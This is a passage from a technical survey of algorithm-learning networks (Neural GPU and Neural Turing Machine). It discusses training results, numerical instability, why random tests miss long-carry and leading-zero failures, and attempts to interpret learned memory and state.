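| Standard Neural GPU | 70% | 99% | 41% | 53% |
| No cutoff | 58% | 99% | 29% | 45% |
| No dropout | 83% | 100% | 35% | 46% |
| One set of weights from the start | 67% | 77% | 44% | 62% |
| Gradient noise added | 72% | 100% | 43% | 53% |
| Batch normalization added | 85% | 100% | 26% | 24% |
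| Residual layers in place of gated ones | 20% | 91% | 16% | 18% |

Enlarging the standard network to 256 maps let it fit the training data in 100% of runs, but it still generalized to longer inputs in only 53%. The 53% is an average over tasks, so runs could succeed about half the time on every task, or nearly always on some tasks and almost never on others.

In the smaller network, batch normalization, which rescales the values in a layer to a standard average and spread, raised the success rate on training data from 70% to 85% but lowered the rate on longer inputs from 41% to 26%. Dropout had the opposite effect, making the training examples harder to fit and generalization more likely. In both cases, choosing the version with the lower training error would mean choosing the one less likely to generalize.

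With 128 maps, using a single set of weights instead of relaxation made it harder to fit the examples, but the success rate on longer inputs was 9 points higher. This is weak evidence that relaxation hurts generalization, because chance alone could easily shift each figure by 3 or 4 points. It also doesn't contradict Kaiser and Sutskever's finding that relaxation helps, because they observed the benefit on multiplication with 24 maps, and an average over 13 tasks could hide it.

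Gradient noise made almost no difference in these runs, although it doubled the proportion of good multipliers from 0.4% to 0.8% in the larger experiment. Both findings can be correct, because such a small increase on one hard task would not show up in 195 runs spread over 13 tasks. Kaiser and Sutskever's paper presents gradient noise as important, but Price and colleagues found it switched off in the released code, so it is unclear how much it contributed to the original results.

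### From binary to decimal

A curriculum can also change the task itself, as it did when Price and colleagues used easier number bases to prepare networks for decimal multiplication. They compared several orders of bases:

| Order of bases | 128 maps | 256 maps | 512 maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 only | Fails | Fails | Struggles |
| 2, then 10 | Fails | Struggles | Struggles |
| 2, then 5, then 10 | Struggles | Works | Works |
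| 2, then 4, then 10 | Works | Works | Works |

Using base 4 instead of base 5 as an intermediate step helped about as much as doubling the network from 128 to 256 maps. This is probably because each base-4 digit stands for exactly two bits, so a procedure for binary numbers needs less change to work in base 4.

The networks with 512 maps trained only on decimal numbers had enough capacity to reach zero training error, but they still failed on long inputs. Even the networks with 128 maps learned a procedure that generalized when they started from weights that could already multiply in base 4. The choice of starting weights therefore mattered more than a fourfold increase in maps.

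### The improved Neural GPU of 2017

Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, made success much more common by changing the network. They used a grid one cell wide with 96 maps, and one layer per step instead of two. They also dropped relaxation and trained on all lengths at once instead of following a curriculum. With 96 maps, the new network's kernels contain about 83,000 weights, compared with 31,000 in the original. The paper describes the new network as having fewer parameters, which is true only when both networks have the same number of maps.

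The most important change was to use hard nonlinearities throughout. Freivalds and Liepins replaced tanh with a straight line cut off at −1 and 1, $\max(-1, \min(1, x))$, and the sigmoid with a similar line cut off at 0 and 1. Gates and stored values can then be exactly at their limits, where small errors in the input have no effect. As with the gate cutoff, the gradient is zero beyond the limits, so a unit that is there for every input stops learning.

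To prevent this, they added a saturation cost to the loss. The paper prints it as

$$\min(0,\ |x| - 0.9),$$

but a maximum must be meant. As printed, the cost is zero for every $|x|$ above 0.9, so it does nothing for a unit that is stuck, and it rewards all other units for moving toward zero. With $\max(0, |x| - 0.9)$, a unit at $x = 3$ costs 2.1, and gradient descent pulls it back toward the range where it can learn. Freivalds and Liepins kept the total saturation cost 100 times smaller than the main loss, so units could presumably still sit at their limits where that reduced errors.

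They also introduced diagonal gates. In the original network, an update gate can preserve a number only in the cell where it already is. To move a number, the network has to rebuild it in the next cell through a weighted sum and a tanh, which can distort it. Freivalds and Liepins divided the maps into three groups and gave each a different source for the old state:

$$s_t = u_t \odot \tilde{s}_t + (1 - u_t) \odot c_t$$

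Here $c_t$ is the candidate, and $\tilde{s}_t$ is the cell's own previous state for one group of maps, the left neighbor's for another, and the right neighbor's for the last. When the gate is 1, a number in either of the last two groups moves exactly one cell per step, unchanged. The hand-made addition rule needed this kind of movement for its traveling bits. In images of a trained multiplier's state over time, patterns run along the directions of the gates.

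Freivalds and Liepins also changed how dropout is applied. At a rate of 9% per step, a number has only a 2% chance of getting through 41 steps without being set to zero. They say the original program had to lower the rate in proportion to the length of the input to limit this loss. They applied dropout only to the candidate, so a number that a gate is preserving stays intact.

Five networks of each design were trained on binary multiplication. The new design needed about 800 steps to get 99% of the bits right on 200-bit numbers, while the paper reports 30,000 steps for the original. The actual saving is smaller because each step of the new method computes gradients for all lengths. Still, the new networks consistently reached 99% in under 15 minutes on one graphics card, while the original reached 90% only in some runs.

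Removing the changes one at a time showed which mattered. With ordinary tanh and sigmoid functions, the networks easily fitted the training examples but did poorly on 200-bit numbers. Hard nonlinearities without the saturation cost made training unstable, and performance slowly declined after 6,000 steps. Without diagonal gates, training was slower and less stable.

The introduction overstates how well the networks generalize. It claims that all the trained models stay below 1% error on inputs 100 times as long as those in training. But the evaluation section reports that at that length all five got more than 90% of the bits right and only two got more than 99%. The evaluation is the more believable of the two, since it describes the individual runs. (The paper is also inconsistent about the learning rate, which is 0.005 in one place and 0.05 in another, so anyone repeating the experiment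 would have to check the code.)

At the longest length, the best of the five networks got 19 of 1,024 answers wrong, an exact-match rate of 98.1%. Most of the networks made a few errors even on short inputs, including some from the training set. The new design made good networks common, but all five made some errors, whereas Kaiser and Sutskever's search had produced networks with no errors in any test they ran. Freivalds and Liepins say it is unclear why some models generalize and others don't.

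The new design still failed to learn multiplication with ordinary decimal digits, but succeeded when each digit was written as four bits with a special mark on the first bit. After training on 5-digit numbers, two of five networks with 192 maps had less than 1% error on 50-digit numbers. This encoding makes the input four times as long and the computation about 16 times as large.

### Unstable arithmetic in the Neural Turing Machine

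A Neural Turing Machine takes about 41 steps to copy 20 vectors, as many as a Neural GPU takes for 41 symbols. The Neural Turing Machine's steps are harder to train through because a head's position at one step affects what it can read at all later steps. Sharpening makes later steps even more sensitive to earlier positions. If a head stays still with its weight split between two distant cells and sharpens with an exponent of 3, each step cubes the ratio of the two weights. A split of 50.001% to 49.999% then becomes about 91% to 9% after ten steps.

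While the cells are nearly tied, a tiny change in the early weighting has a very large effect on the later one, and the gradient can explode. Such a change can come from the network's random starting weights, so two seeds can easily send a head to different cells. Once one cell has almost all the weight, the gradient nearly vanishes. Graves and colleagues limited every component of the gradient to the range from −10 to 10, which prevents huge updates but not vanishing gradients.

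Sharpening can also stop training altogether. If a weighting is spread evenly over 128 cells, each cell has a weight of $1/128 = 2^{-7}$. Raising each weight to the power 22 gives $2^{-154}$, but the smallest positive number in the standard 32-bit format is $2^{-149}$, so all the powers round to zero and the head divides zero by zero. The result, NaN ("not a number"), spreads through the gradient into the network's weights and ruins the run. Collier and Beel (2018), in *Implementing Neural Turing Machines*, examined seven open-source versions and found reports of NaN gradients for three of them.

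Collier and Beel's program limits the controller's outputs to the range from −20 to 20, which keeps the sharpening exponent at or below about 21. With 128 cells, the powers in the worst case are then around $2^{-147}$, just large enough to represent. With 256 cells, they would be around $2^{-168}$ and round to zero. The limit therefore works for the memory size they used, but it could fail with a larger memory.

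Faria and Candido Junior removed the problem at its source by computing the same formula with logarithms:

$$w(i) = \exp\Big(\gamma \log \tilde{w}(i) - \log \sum_j \exp\big(\gamma \log \tilde{w}(j)\big)\Big)$$

Writing $a_j$ for $\gamma \log \tilde{w}(j)$, the program calculates the logarithm of the sum as

$$\log \sum_j e^{a_j} = a_{\max} + \log \sum_j e^{a_j - a_{\max}}.$$

The largest term in the new sum is $e^0 = 1$, so the sum can't round to zero, whatever the exponent or the number of cells.

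### What the memory contains at the start

The 2014 paper leaves several choices to the programmer, including the contents of memory before the first input. Graves and colleagues say only that they reset it to "bias values". Five of the seven open-source versions filled it with random numbers. Collier and Beel compared this with a small constant, $10^{-6}$, in every position, and with starting contents learned by gradient descent. They trained each version ten times on three tasks:

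| Task | Speed of constant memory compared with learned | Compared with random |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 3.5 times as fast | Random failed in the time allowed |
| Repeat copy | 1.43 times as fast | 1.35 times as fast |
| Associative recall | 1.15 times as fast | 5.3 times as fast |

Collier and Beel don't establish why the constant works best, but the addressing formulas suggest a reason. If all the unused rows are identical, a search by content gives them equal weight, and anything the network writes is easy to distinguish from them. Random rows can match a key by accident. Their initial values also remain after a write unless the network erases them completely, which it has not yet learned to do early in training.

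These comparisons use the median of ten runs, which would look good even if four of the ten had failed. The tests also used the same range of lengths as the training. The comparisons are good evidence about how to make a Neural Turing Machine learn a task quickly, but they don't measure how often it generalizes.

The size of the memory also matters. Zhang, Yu and Zhou (2015) found in *Structured Memory for Neural Turing Machines* that training often succeeded with a small memory but was difficult with a large one, where the test loss sometimes jumped sharply. Faria and Candido Junior trained with 96 locations and increased the number to 256 only for testing.

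The experiments also used the constant starting memory, began with every head focused on the first cell, and computed the sharpening with logarithms. Across six tasks with ten seeds each, the original design still generalized perfectly in only 35% of runs, and the parallel version, P-NTM, in 55%. Numerical stability lets a run continue but doesn't determine which procedure the network learns.

When P-NTM fails, it tends to fail abruptly, with many runs falling to zero accuracy between lengths 70 and 120. Faria and Candido Junior suspect the rule that keeps head movements sharp by removing shift weights below 0.01 at test time. Suppose a head should always move forward, but a network trained with one seed puts 0.5% of the shift weight on staying put. The rule removes that 0.5%, and the head moves perfectly at any length. If a network trained with another seed puts 2% on staying put, the rule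 does not remove it. After 40 steps, the correct cell still has 45% of the weight, more than any other cell, but after 120 steps it has only 9%. The two networks could perform about equally well at the lengths used in training.

### What a seed selects

The training examples determine what a network should output after a limited number of steps, but many different state transitions give the same outputs on short inputs. For example, an update gate just below 1 and a gate at exactly 1 can give the same answers on 20-bit numbers, so the training loss barely distinguishes them. Only the gate at exactly 1 preserves a number through the 8,002 layers used for 2,000-bit numbers.

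A seed selects one of these state transitions by setting the starting weights and the order of the examples. Gradient descent then changes the network little once it gets the short examples right. This explains why nearly all of Kaiser and Sutskever's multiplication models could fit the training data while only a few worked at 2,000 bits. It also explains why training in base 4 first could help with decimal numbers, since decimal training then started from different weights. No one has identified what makes one set of starting weights better than another. Price and colleagues varied the starting weights and the order of the data together, so their results can't separate the two effects.

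Other architectures behave similarly. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition problems of length up to 35 and tested them on problems of length 40, using hundreds of seeds for each network size. At many sizes, the networks fell into two separate groups, one that did well on the longer problems and one that did badly. Larger networks were more likely to land in the successful group. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error, so the all-or-nothing score did not create them. Price and colleagues had seen a similar split among 1,121 decimal adders.

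A model also needs a minimum size to generalize with any seed. Transformers with one layer learned the training lengths perfectly but never generalized beyond them, however wide they were. Above the minimum size, more capacity makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports related behavior in language models with 14 million to 410 million weights, using ten seeds for each size. Some abilities appeared suddenly, at unpredictable points in training, when a model learned the attention patterns they depend on.

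Since training error doesn't show which networks are good, someone has to test them on longer inputs with known answers. This is easy in arithmetic, where an ordinary program can compute as many answers as needed. A learned algorithm would be most useful for a task that no existing program can solve, but correct answers for long inputs may be hard to get for such a task. Without such answers, running more seeds would produce more candidate networks but no reliable way to choose among them.

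## Does passing long random tests show that the algorithm was learned?

A network can pass tests on long random inputs and still have learned a faulty procedure. Price and colleagues trained Neural GPUs that got more than 99% of random additions exactly right, even with numbers much longer than those in training. The networks failed much more often on structured inputs, which have a regular pattern that random sampling almost never produces.

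### Carries that travel too far

The structured additions contained long carry chains. What happens to a carry at any position of a binary addition depends on the two bits there:

| Bits at the position | Probability for random numbers | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1/4 | Starts a carry |
| One 1 and one 0 | 1/2 | Passes an arriving carry on |
| 0 and 0 | 1/4 | Stops an arriving carry |

Written with the lowest bit first, 7 + 1 is 1110 + 1000. The first position starts a carry, the next two pass it on, and the fourth stops it, so the carry chain is three positions long. Adding 1 to a row of 1s makes a chain as long as the row. The sum is a row of 0s followed by a single 1, and every bit after the first depends on the carry from the lowest position.

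Price and colleagues found that their binary adders usually failed when a carry had to pass through more than about 20 positions. Most of their decimal adders became unreliable after about 6 positions.

Inputs that produce long carries are common outside random tests. Computers usually store −1 as a row of 1s, for example, so adding 1 to −1 sends a carry through every position.

### Why random tests don't reveal the fault

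A carry chain of at least $k$ positions needs one position that starts a carry and $k-1$ that pass it on. The probability that one begins at a given place is therefore

$$\frac14 \times \left(\frac12\right)^{k-1} = 2^{-(k+1)}.$$

The chance that a 20-position carry chain begins at a given position is about one in 2 million. Longer numbers offer more places for a chain to begin, but the carries they test grow much more slowly than the numbers do. The longest chain typically has about 3 positions in a random 20-bit addition and about 10 in a random 2,000-bit addition.

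Carry chains of 10 positions were also common in training. If the bits were uniformly random, Kaiser and Sutskever's 200,000 training examples would have contained several hundred chains that long and about one chain of 16 or more. The chance that at least one example had a chain of 20 was about 0.5%. A network that had learned to carry only as far as its training examples required would get most random 2,000-bit additions right.

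This makes it possible to reconcile the 2015 results with those of 2016. Kaiser and Sutskever reported no errors on any input they tested, but they did not say how many inputs that was. Suppose an adder is perfect except that it fails whenever a carry chain reaches a certain length. The table shows how likely it is to pass a test on random 2,000-bit numbers without a single error:

| Shortest chain that causes an error | Additions with such a chain | Chance of no errors in 1,000 additions | Chance of no errors in 10,000 additions |
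|---|---|---|---|
| 15 positions | 1 in 34 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 20 positions | 1 in 1,060 | 39% | 0.01% |
| 25 positions | 1 in 34,000 | 97% | 74% |
| 30 positions | 1 in 1.1 million | 99.9% | 99% |

A perfect score on 10,000 random additions would be good evidence that the network can carry through 15 positions, and fairly good evidence for 20. It would be almost no evidence for 30, because the test has only about a 1% chance of including a carry chain that long.

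Price and colleagues trained their own networks, so their results don't prove that the adders of 2015 had the same fault. Kaiser and Sutskever picked the best of 729 runs, and one of those networks may have been able to carry unusually far, but their tests could not have shown this. They did say that the multiplier generalized perfectly as far as they could test, but this qualification was about the length of the numbers, not the kind of numbers.

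### How far 1,121 adders could carry

Price and colleagues trained 1,121 networks on decimal addition to find out how much the seed matters. The sample command for these runs trains a network with 128 maps on decimal addition alone, for up to 100,000 steps. Kaiser and Price published it with the code in *neural-gpu*.

About 94% of the networks failed at 7 to 9 carries. Another 5.5%, or about 62 networks, worked up to at least 33 carries, and the best reached 112. Almost none failed between those two ranges.

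Long carries are even rarer in decimal addition than in binary. Two random digits start a carry 45% of the time, but they pass one on only if they add up to 9, which happens 10% of the time. A chain of at least $k$ positions therefore begins at a given place with probability $0.45 \times 0.1^{k-1}$. About one random 100-digit addition in 24,000 has a chain of 7 or more, and one in 2.4 million has a chain of 9 or more. A typical network from the large group would score above 99.99% on random 100-digit numbers if it failed only on long carries. A random test of reasonable size could not reveal which network reached 112 carries.

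Extrapolating from this distribution, Price and colleagues estimated that it would take 200 million trials to find a network that can carry through 1,000 digits. This estimate is very uncertain, since a power law drawn through just two of their results (5.5% of networks reaching 33 carries, and one in 1,121 reaching 112) gives about 2 million. Either number is far too large for a practical search, and a network found this way could still fail at 2,000 digits.

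### Two times two, with leading zeros

Multiplication failed on some inputs that involve no carrying. Price and colleagues describe a decimal multiplication network that is nearly perfect on random numbers of up to 100 digits and gets 2 × 2 right. The same network failed when they put 99 zeros in front of each 2. The answer should have been 199 zeros followed by a 4, but the network's output had the digits 2233333333770 among the zeros.

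The networks failed on only some multiplications of single digits padded with leading zeros. In the examples that Price and colleagues print, the answers to 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 3 × 5 are correct, but those to 2 × 1, 2 × 2, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4 are wrong. One network failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits when they had many leading zeros. Networks trained with different seeds failed on different pairs, but all of them failed on long carries.

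Random sampling has no realistic chance of producing these inputs either. A random 100-digit number starts with 99 zeros about once in $10^{99}$ draws.

Price and colleagues also tested the multiplier on pairs of numbers whose product is $k^{100}$ or $k^{100}-1$, which require long carries. Small decimal examples are 8 × 125 = 1,000 and 27 × 37 = 999. In 8 × 125, the units give 40, the tens give 16 plus the carried 4, and the hundreds give 8 plus the carried 2, so every digit after the units depends on a carry. The multiplier failed on these pairs and on other very symmetric numbers.

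"Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU" compares these failures to adversarial examples, which are inputs that look almost the same as ordinary ones but cause an image classifier to give a wrong answer. Finding an adversarial image usually takes a deliberate search, but a row of 1s or a row of 0s is among the first inputs a programmer would try when testing an adder or a multiplier.

Because of these results, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, score random numbers separately from numbers that repeat a single digit. Repeated digits test symmetry well, but they don't test long carries. In 777 + 555 every position starts its own carry, and in 444 + 555 no position does, so no carry has to travel through a chain of positions.

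### A wrong procedure, or the right one with limited reach?

Price and colleagues define the true algorithm as one that is correct on all possible inputs. By that standard, a single wrong sum shows that a network has not learned addition. The network might be using a different procedure that agrees with addition on typical inputs, or it might be using the right procedure but carrying it out too imprecisely for the result to stay correct over many steps.

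A hypothetical windowed adder works out the carry into each position by looking only at the 20 positions below it. It finds the nearest one where the two numbers have the same bit, and assumes a carry if both bits are 1 and no carry if both are 0. If the bits differ in all 20 positions, it assumes no carry. This adder never passes a carry from one position to the next, yet it would get fewer than one in 1,000 random 2,000-bit additions wrong.

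A fading adder passes the carry from each position to the next, as in the schoolbook method, but the signal loses 3% of its strength each time. If the adder treats anything above half strength as a carry, it can pass a carry correctly across 22 positions but loses it at the 23rd.

When either adder adds 1 to a long row of 1s, it produces roughly 20 correct 0s and then a row of wrong 1s, so their outputs are almost useless for telling them apart. If the machine were made precise enough that the signal stopped fading, the fading adder would become correct at every length, but the windowed adder would still use only 20 positions.

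The small group of adders that reached 33 to 112 carries is the best evidence for a fading signal. Price and colleagues used training examples of length 20 in their carry experiments, and if these adders had the same training range, no example could have contained a carry chain of 33 positions. A windowed adder would have needed a window wider than any number it was trained on, and training would not have favored such a window. A local rule that passes the carry along would work beyond 20 positions without further learning. With the same half-strength threshold, a loss of about 2% per position would give a limit of 33 carries, and a loss of 0.6% would give 112.

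Freivalds and Liepins's multiplication experiments also suggest that precision matters. Hard nonlinearities improved generalization more than any other change, as one would expect if the older networks had a workable procedure but failed because errors accumulated. But the tests used random numbers, so they don't show whether the improved networks could handle long carries. Accumulated error also doesn't easily explain why most of the improved networks made mistakes on short inputs, where it has few steps to build up.

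The failures on leading zeros are harder to explain by limited reach. The padded 2 × 2 has no carries, and it takes the same number of steps as a random 100-digit product, which the same network usually gets right. Its digits also have no farther to travel. Small errors may partly cancel when the digits vary but add up in a long row of 0s, in which case imprecision would still be to blame, but no one has shown that this happens. The simpler explanation is that training never constrained what the network does with a long row of 0s, so the result depends on the random seed. That would also explain why different networks fail on different pairs.

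When a Neural GPU adds 2,000-bit numbers, it runs for about eight times the minimum number of steps a carry needs to cross them. Whatever stops a carry after 20 positions must therefore be in the learned weights, not a lack of time.

Some of the other evidence fits both explanations. The adders' typical limits are close to the longest carries that training would have contained. In a binary training set the size of Kaiser and Sutskever's, the longest carry would be about 16 positions, and the binary adders failed after about 20. A decimal set of the same size would contain about five chains of 6 or more positions and probably none of 7 or more, and most decimal adders became unreliable after about 6. A windowed adder would have learned a window just wide enough for its examples. In a fading adder, training would have reduced the fading only until the examples came out right. A result from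 Price and colleagues also fits both explanations. When they deliberately added long carries to the training examples of length 20, the networks learned to carry through 20 positions but still did poorly on longer chains.

An experiment on the network's state could test whether a trained adder fails beyond 20 carries because it learned the wrong rule or because it loses precision. The experimenter would first record the values that the adder's cells normally take during short, correct additions. During a long addition, a program would then round every number in the state to the nearest recorded value after each step, with no retraining. If the limit rose from 20 carries to several hundred, the network had the right rule and was losing precision. If the limit stayed at 20 while short additions still came out right, the rule would be wrong. The experimenter would need to check the short additions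 because rounding could also destroy information that the network stores in small differences between values.

A less invasive version would run the unmodified network on two additions that differ only in the lowest bit, such as a row of 1s plus 1 and the same row plus 0. The difference between the two states at each step shows how far the effect of that bit has spread. In a fading adder, the difference would shrink steadily from one position to the next, while in a windowed adder it would stay strong up to the edge of the window and then stop. Both experiments would be especially useful on the two groups of decimal adders, because the 94% that broke down by 9 carries and the 5.5% that reached at least 33 may well have learned different rules.

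## What can be read from the memory and internal state?

Telling a windowed adder from a fading one requires looking at the numbers inside the network while it runs. This is easier in a Neural Turing Machine than in a Neural GPU, because each of its reads and writes has a time and a location. In a plot of a head's weighting, with time on one axis and memory location on the other, a well-focused head appears as one bright mark per step.

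### Programs inferred from plots

Graves and colleagues made such a plot for a single copied sequence. While the input arrives, the write head moves forward by one location per step. During the output, the read head visits the same locations in the same order, and the vectors it reads match the ones written there. They inferred this program:

1. Move the head to a starting location.
2. Write the input vector there and move forward by one location. Repeat until the end signal.
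3. Return to the starting location.
4. Read a vector, output it and move forward by one location. Repeat.

They say only that they "believe" the network does this, but the plot supports most of it well, since it shows the head movements in steps 2 and 4. Step 3 is less clear. To find the start by content, the controller needs a key that matches something stored there, but the first input vector is random, and a feedforward controller has no state in which to remember it. It would have to mark the start some other way, perhaps with a fixed vector in a neighboring location.

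In the plot for repeat copy, the read head also visits a separate location, which may be a sign of such a marker. Graves and colleagues think this location sends the head back to the start for the next repetition, like a "goto" statement in a program. They did not test this, for example by erasing the location and checking whether the loop broke.

The program for associative recall is less obvious. After the query, the head jumps straight to the first vector of the correct answer. Graves and colleagues traced this jump to the delimiters, the signals that separate the items. At each delimiter, the network writes a different extra vector, so the memory contains item A, an extra vector, item B, another extra vector, and so on. When the query is item A, the head's key matches the extra vector after A. The head then shifts by one location and reads B.

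The match and the shift were observed directly in the network's lookup, although only on one test list. The claim that the extra vector is a compressed copy of the item before it is an interpretation. It is plausible because the controller has to produce the same vector again from the query alone, and a location with 20 numbers has room for an item's 18 bits. It could be tested by changing one bit of an item and seeing how the extra vector changes. This test would also show whether similar items get similar keys, which could cause errors on long lists.

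In the dynamic N-grams task, the read head goes to the same location whenever the same five bits recur, and the write head writes there one step later. The vectors it adds after a 1 are roughly opposite to those it adds after a 0. Graves and colleagues "postulate" that each location keeps a tally for one five-bit context. They also noticed that the writes become fainter as a context recurs, and suggested that the memory stores a ratio rather than separate counts.

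The formula for the best prediction supports this suggestion. If $p$ is the current prediction for a context and $x$ is the bit that follows its $k$-th occurrence, the formula is equivalent to the update

$$p_{\text{new}} = p + \frac{x - p}{k+1}.$$

A write with weight $w$ that erases fully and adds $x$ turns a stored $p$ into $(1-w)p + wx$, which is the same update if $w = 1/(k+1)$. A perfect predictor could therefore store $p$ directly and write with weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. This method needs fading writes, but the 2014 paper doesn't report whether the weights fell at that rate. The plot also suggested the cause of a bad prediction. The last five bits were 01101, but the head appears to have gone to the location for 01111.

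Sorting is the only task for which Graves and colleagues checked their hypothesis with a calculation. They had asked for 16 outputs because they wondered whether the network would learn heap sort, a standard method that arranges data in a tree. The plots suggested that the network uses a simpler method, writing each vector to a location chosen by its priority and then reading the locations in order. They fitted a linear function of the priority to the observed write locations, and it matched closely.

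Placing vectors by priority can't be the whole procedure, though. If each of 20 random priorities selected one of 128 locations, two or more vectors would land in the same location about 79% of the time. The network must either keep those vectors apart or make mistakes when they collide, and the linear fit doesn't show which.

### Checking a hypothesis about the memory

In *Understanding Memory Modules on Learning Simple Algorithms* (2019), Wang, Zhou and colleagues objected that earlier work had stopped at conjectures based on plots of single cases. They averaged their plots over 500 inputs, wrote a hypothesis as a program, and then checked what the memory contained. They compared a Neural Turing Machine with a stack network, both with LSTM controllers.

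One task was to reverse a sequence of random nine-bit vectors. After training on sequences of up to 5 vectors, both networks could reverse longer ones. The tests used up to 10 vectors and required the whole output to be correct. According to the hypothesis, the Neural Turing Machine, whose 20 memory locations are numbered 0 to 19, starts writing at location 17 and moves forward, wrapping around at the end. Five vectors therefore go into locations 17, 18, 19, 0 and 1. At the end signal, the read head goes to location 1 and moves backward. The stack network pushes each vector onto the stack and later pops them off.

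To check this, Wang and colleagues restricted the inputs to nine different vectors and recorded what one location held at one time step in all 500 runs. They labeled each recording with the input vector that should be there under the hypothesis. Then they plotted the recordings with t-SNE, a method that places similar high-dimensional vectors close together on a plane. Recordings with the same label formed tight clusters. When they deliberately used labels from a wrong hypothesis, the labels were mixed together.

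The second task was to evaluate expressions such as 8 + 6 × 3 / 2 − 4, where the slash means the remainder after division and every intermediate result keeps only its last digit. The training expressions had up to 14 additions and subtractions, and the test expressions had up to 20. Only the stack network generalized. The Neural Turing Machine's accuracy dropped quickly as the expressions got longer, and Wang and colleagues did not analyze what it had learned.

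They inferred a rather clever program for the stack network. It always has an answer ready for the expression so far, and it keeps a backup in case the next operator is a multiplication or a remainder:

| Symbol read | Current term | Answer so far | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| + | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| × | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| / | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
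| − | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

After 8 + 6, the answer is 14, or 4 if only the last digit is kept. The multiplication sign means that the 6 must be multiplied before it is added, so the program restores the 8 and pushes the 6 and the multiplication sign onto the stack. When the 3 arrives, the program takes them off the stack and computes 6 × 3 = 18, keeping only the 8.

This claim is much more detailed than the one about reversal, and the evidence covers less of it. The t-SNE check confirmed that the stack held the predicted combinations. But Wang and colleagues did not check whether the LSTM's state held the current term, the answer, the backup and the pending operators, as it is supposed to. Other programs could use the stack in the same way and keep different things in the LSTM's state.

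A cluster shows that a location contains some information, but not that the network uses it. The LSTM controller had 100 numbers of its own, so it might have stored part of a short sequence there instead of in the memory. Swapping the contents of one location between two runs would settle this, because the corresponding part of the output should change if the network uses that location.

Averages can mislead as well. Wang and colleagues plotted each head's average location, weighted by its attention. A head with its attention split equally between locations 19 and 0, which are neighbors on the ring, would appear at 9.5.

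Even if the memory can be fully interpreted, a recurrent controller's own state remains unexplained. This matters in the repeat copy task, where the plot by Graves and colleagues shows the head going around the loop, but they did not identify where the network stores the number of repetitions it has completed. Counting repetitions is the part of the procedure that failed beyond the training range.

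### Pictures of a Neural GPU

A Neural GPU has no heads to follow. Kaiser and Sutskever published a video of its state, with values of −1 in white, 1 in black and everything else in gray. When the task was to write a sequence twice, they could see part of the data moving down the grid at each step. This interpretation is reasonable because the task mostly requires moving a copy of the data. They did not give a similar explanation for addition or multiplication.

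Freivalds and Liepins printed the states of their improved network as still images, one for each map, with the input at the top and the result at the bottom. Multiplying two 50-digit binary numbers produces 96 images, which together contain about a million values. Patterns along the gate directions appear both in these images and in those for sorting, which otherwise look different.

The directions alone reveal little about the algorithm, because any number that a diagonal gate preserves appears as a diagonal line, whatever the number is for. The images show that the network uses the gates to move data, but not which numbers are input bits, partial sums or carries. Neither paper derives a rule for multiplication from its images.

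*Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes generic interpretations, which describe an architecture and are true for any weights, from specific ones, which explain what a particular set of trained weights does. The paper's example is texture classification, but the distinction also applies here. The comparison between Neural GPUs and cellular automata is generic because it applies equally to a network that multiplies perfectly, one that fails on 2 × 2 with leading zeros, and one that has not been trained.

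A specific interpretation should also let us predict the network's behavior. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. For a Neural GPU that adds, this could mean working out from the weights how far a carry will travel before testing it. The paper divides the work into breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does and testing the descriptions. No one seems to have published a reverse-engineering of a trained Neural GPU that completes these steps, for multiplication or any other task.

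### Why the state is hard to read

The amount of data is the most visible difficulty. Adding two 20-bit numbers takes 41 steps on 41 positions of 96 numbers each, so this short calculation produces

$$96 \times 41 \times 41 = 161{,}376$$

values, even without the gates and the results of the first layer in each step. For 2,000-bit numbers, the total is about 1.5 billion. But all these values come from the same 31,000 or so weights, so nobody would need to read them one by one if the rule itself were clear.

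The rule is unclear partly because the numbers have no assigned meaning. Unlike the hand-made addition rule, a Neural GPU's update rule produces numbers anywhere between −1 and 1, and Kaiser and Sutskever found it interesting that the network learns "without using any discrete state at all". That is true of the design, but a trained network could still keep nearly all its values close to −1 or 1, and then most of them could be read as bits. A histogram of the values would show whether this happens, but neither Neural GPU paper gives one.

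A single bit of information may also be spread over many maps. Sharkey and colleagues cite research on other networks showing that single neurons often respond to several features, and some work suggesting that a representation in a language model can extend over several layers. These findings apply to Neural GPUs only by analogy. The kernels can mix all 24 maps in every layer, so a carry need not have its own map. But each map has its own gate, which makes it convenient to keep information that must be preserved at the same time in the same maps. No one seems to have measured how a trained network divides information among its maps.

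Dropout probably makes the network store information in several places, as Kaiser and Sutskever suggested, because a bit stored in only one place would almost never survive 41 steps at a dropout rate of 9%. If the network keeps four copies and restores the lost ones from the others at each step, the chance that all four disappear at once during those 41 steps is below 0.3%. Redundancy makes it harder to test a part of the network by removing it, because the answers may stay correct even if that part was useful.

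A cell's role also changes during the calculation. All cells share the same weights, so what a cell does depends on its contents, its neighbors and the edges of the grid. In the hand-made rule, for example, a cell first passes bits along and later adds. Something like this must happen in any Neural GPU that adds numbers placed one after the other, so the weights can't be read as a list of steps.

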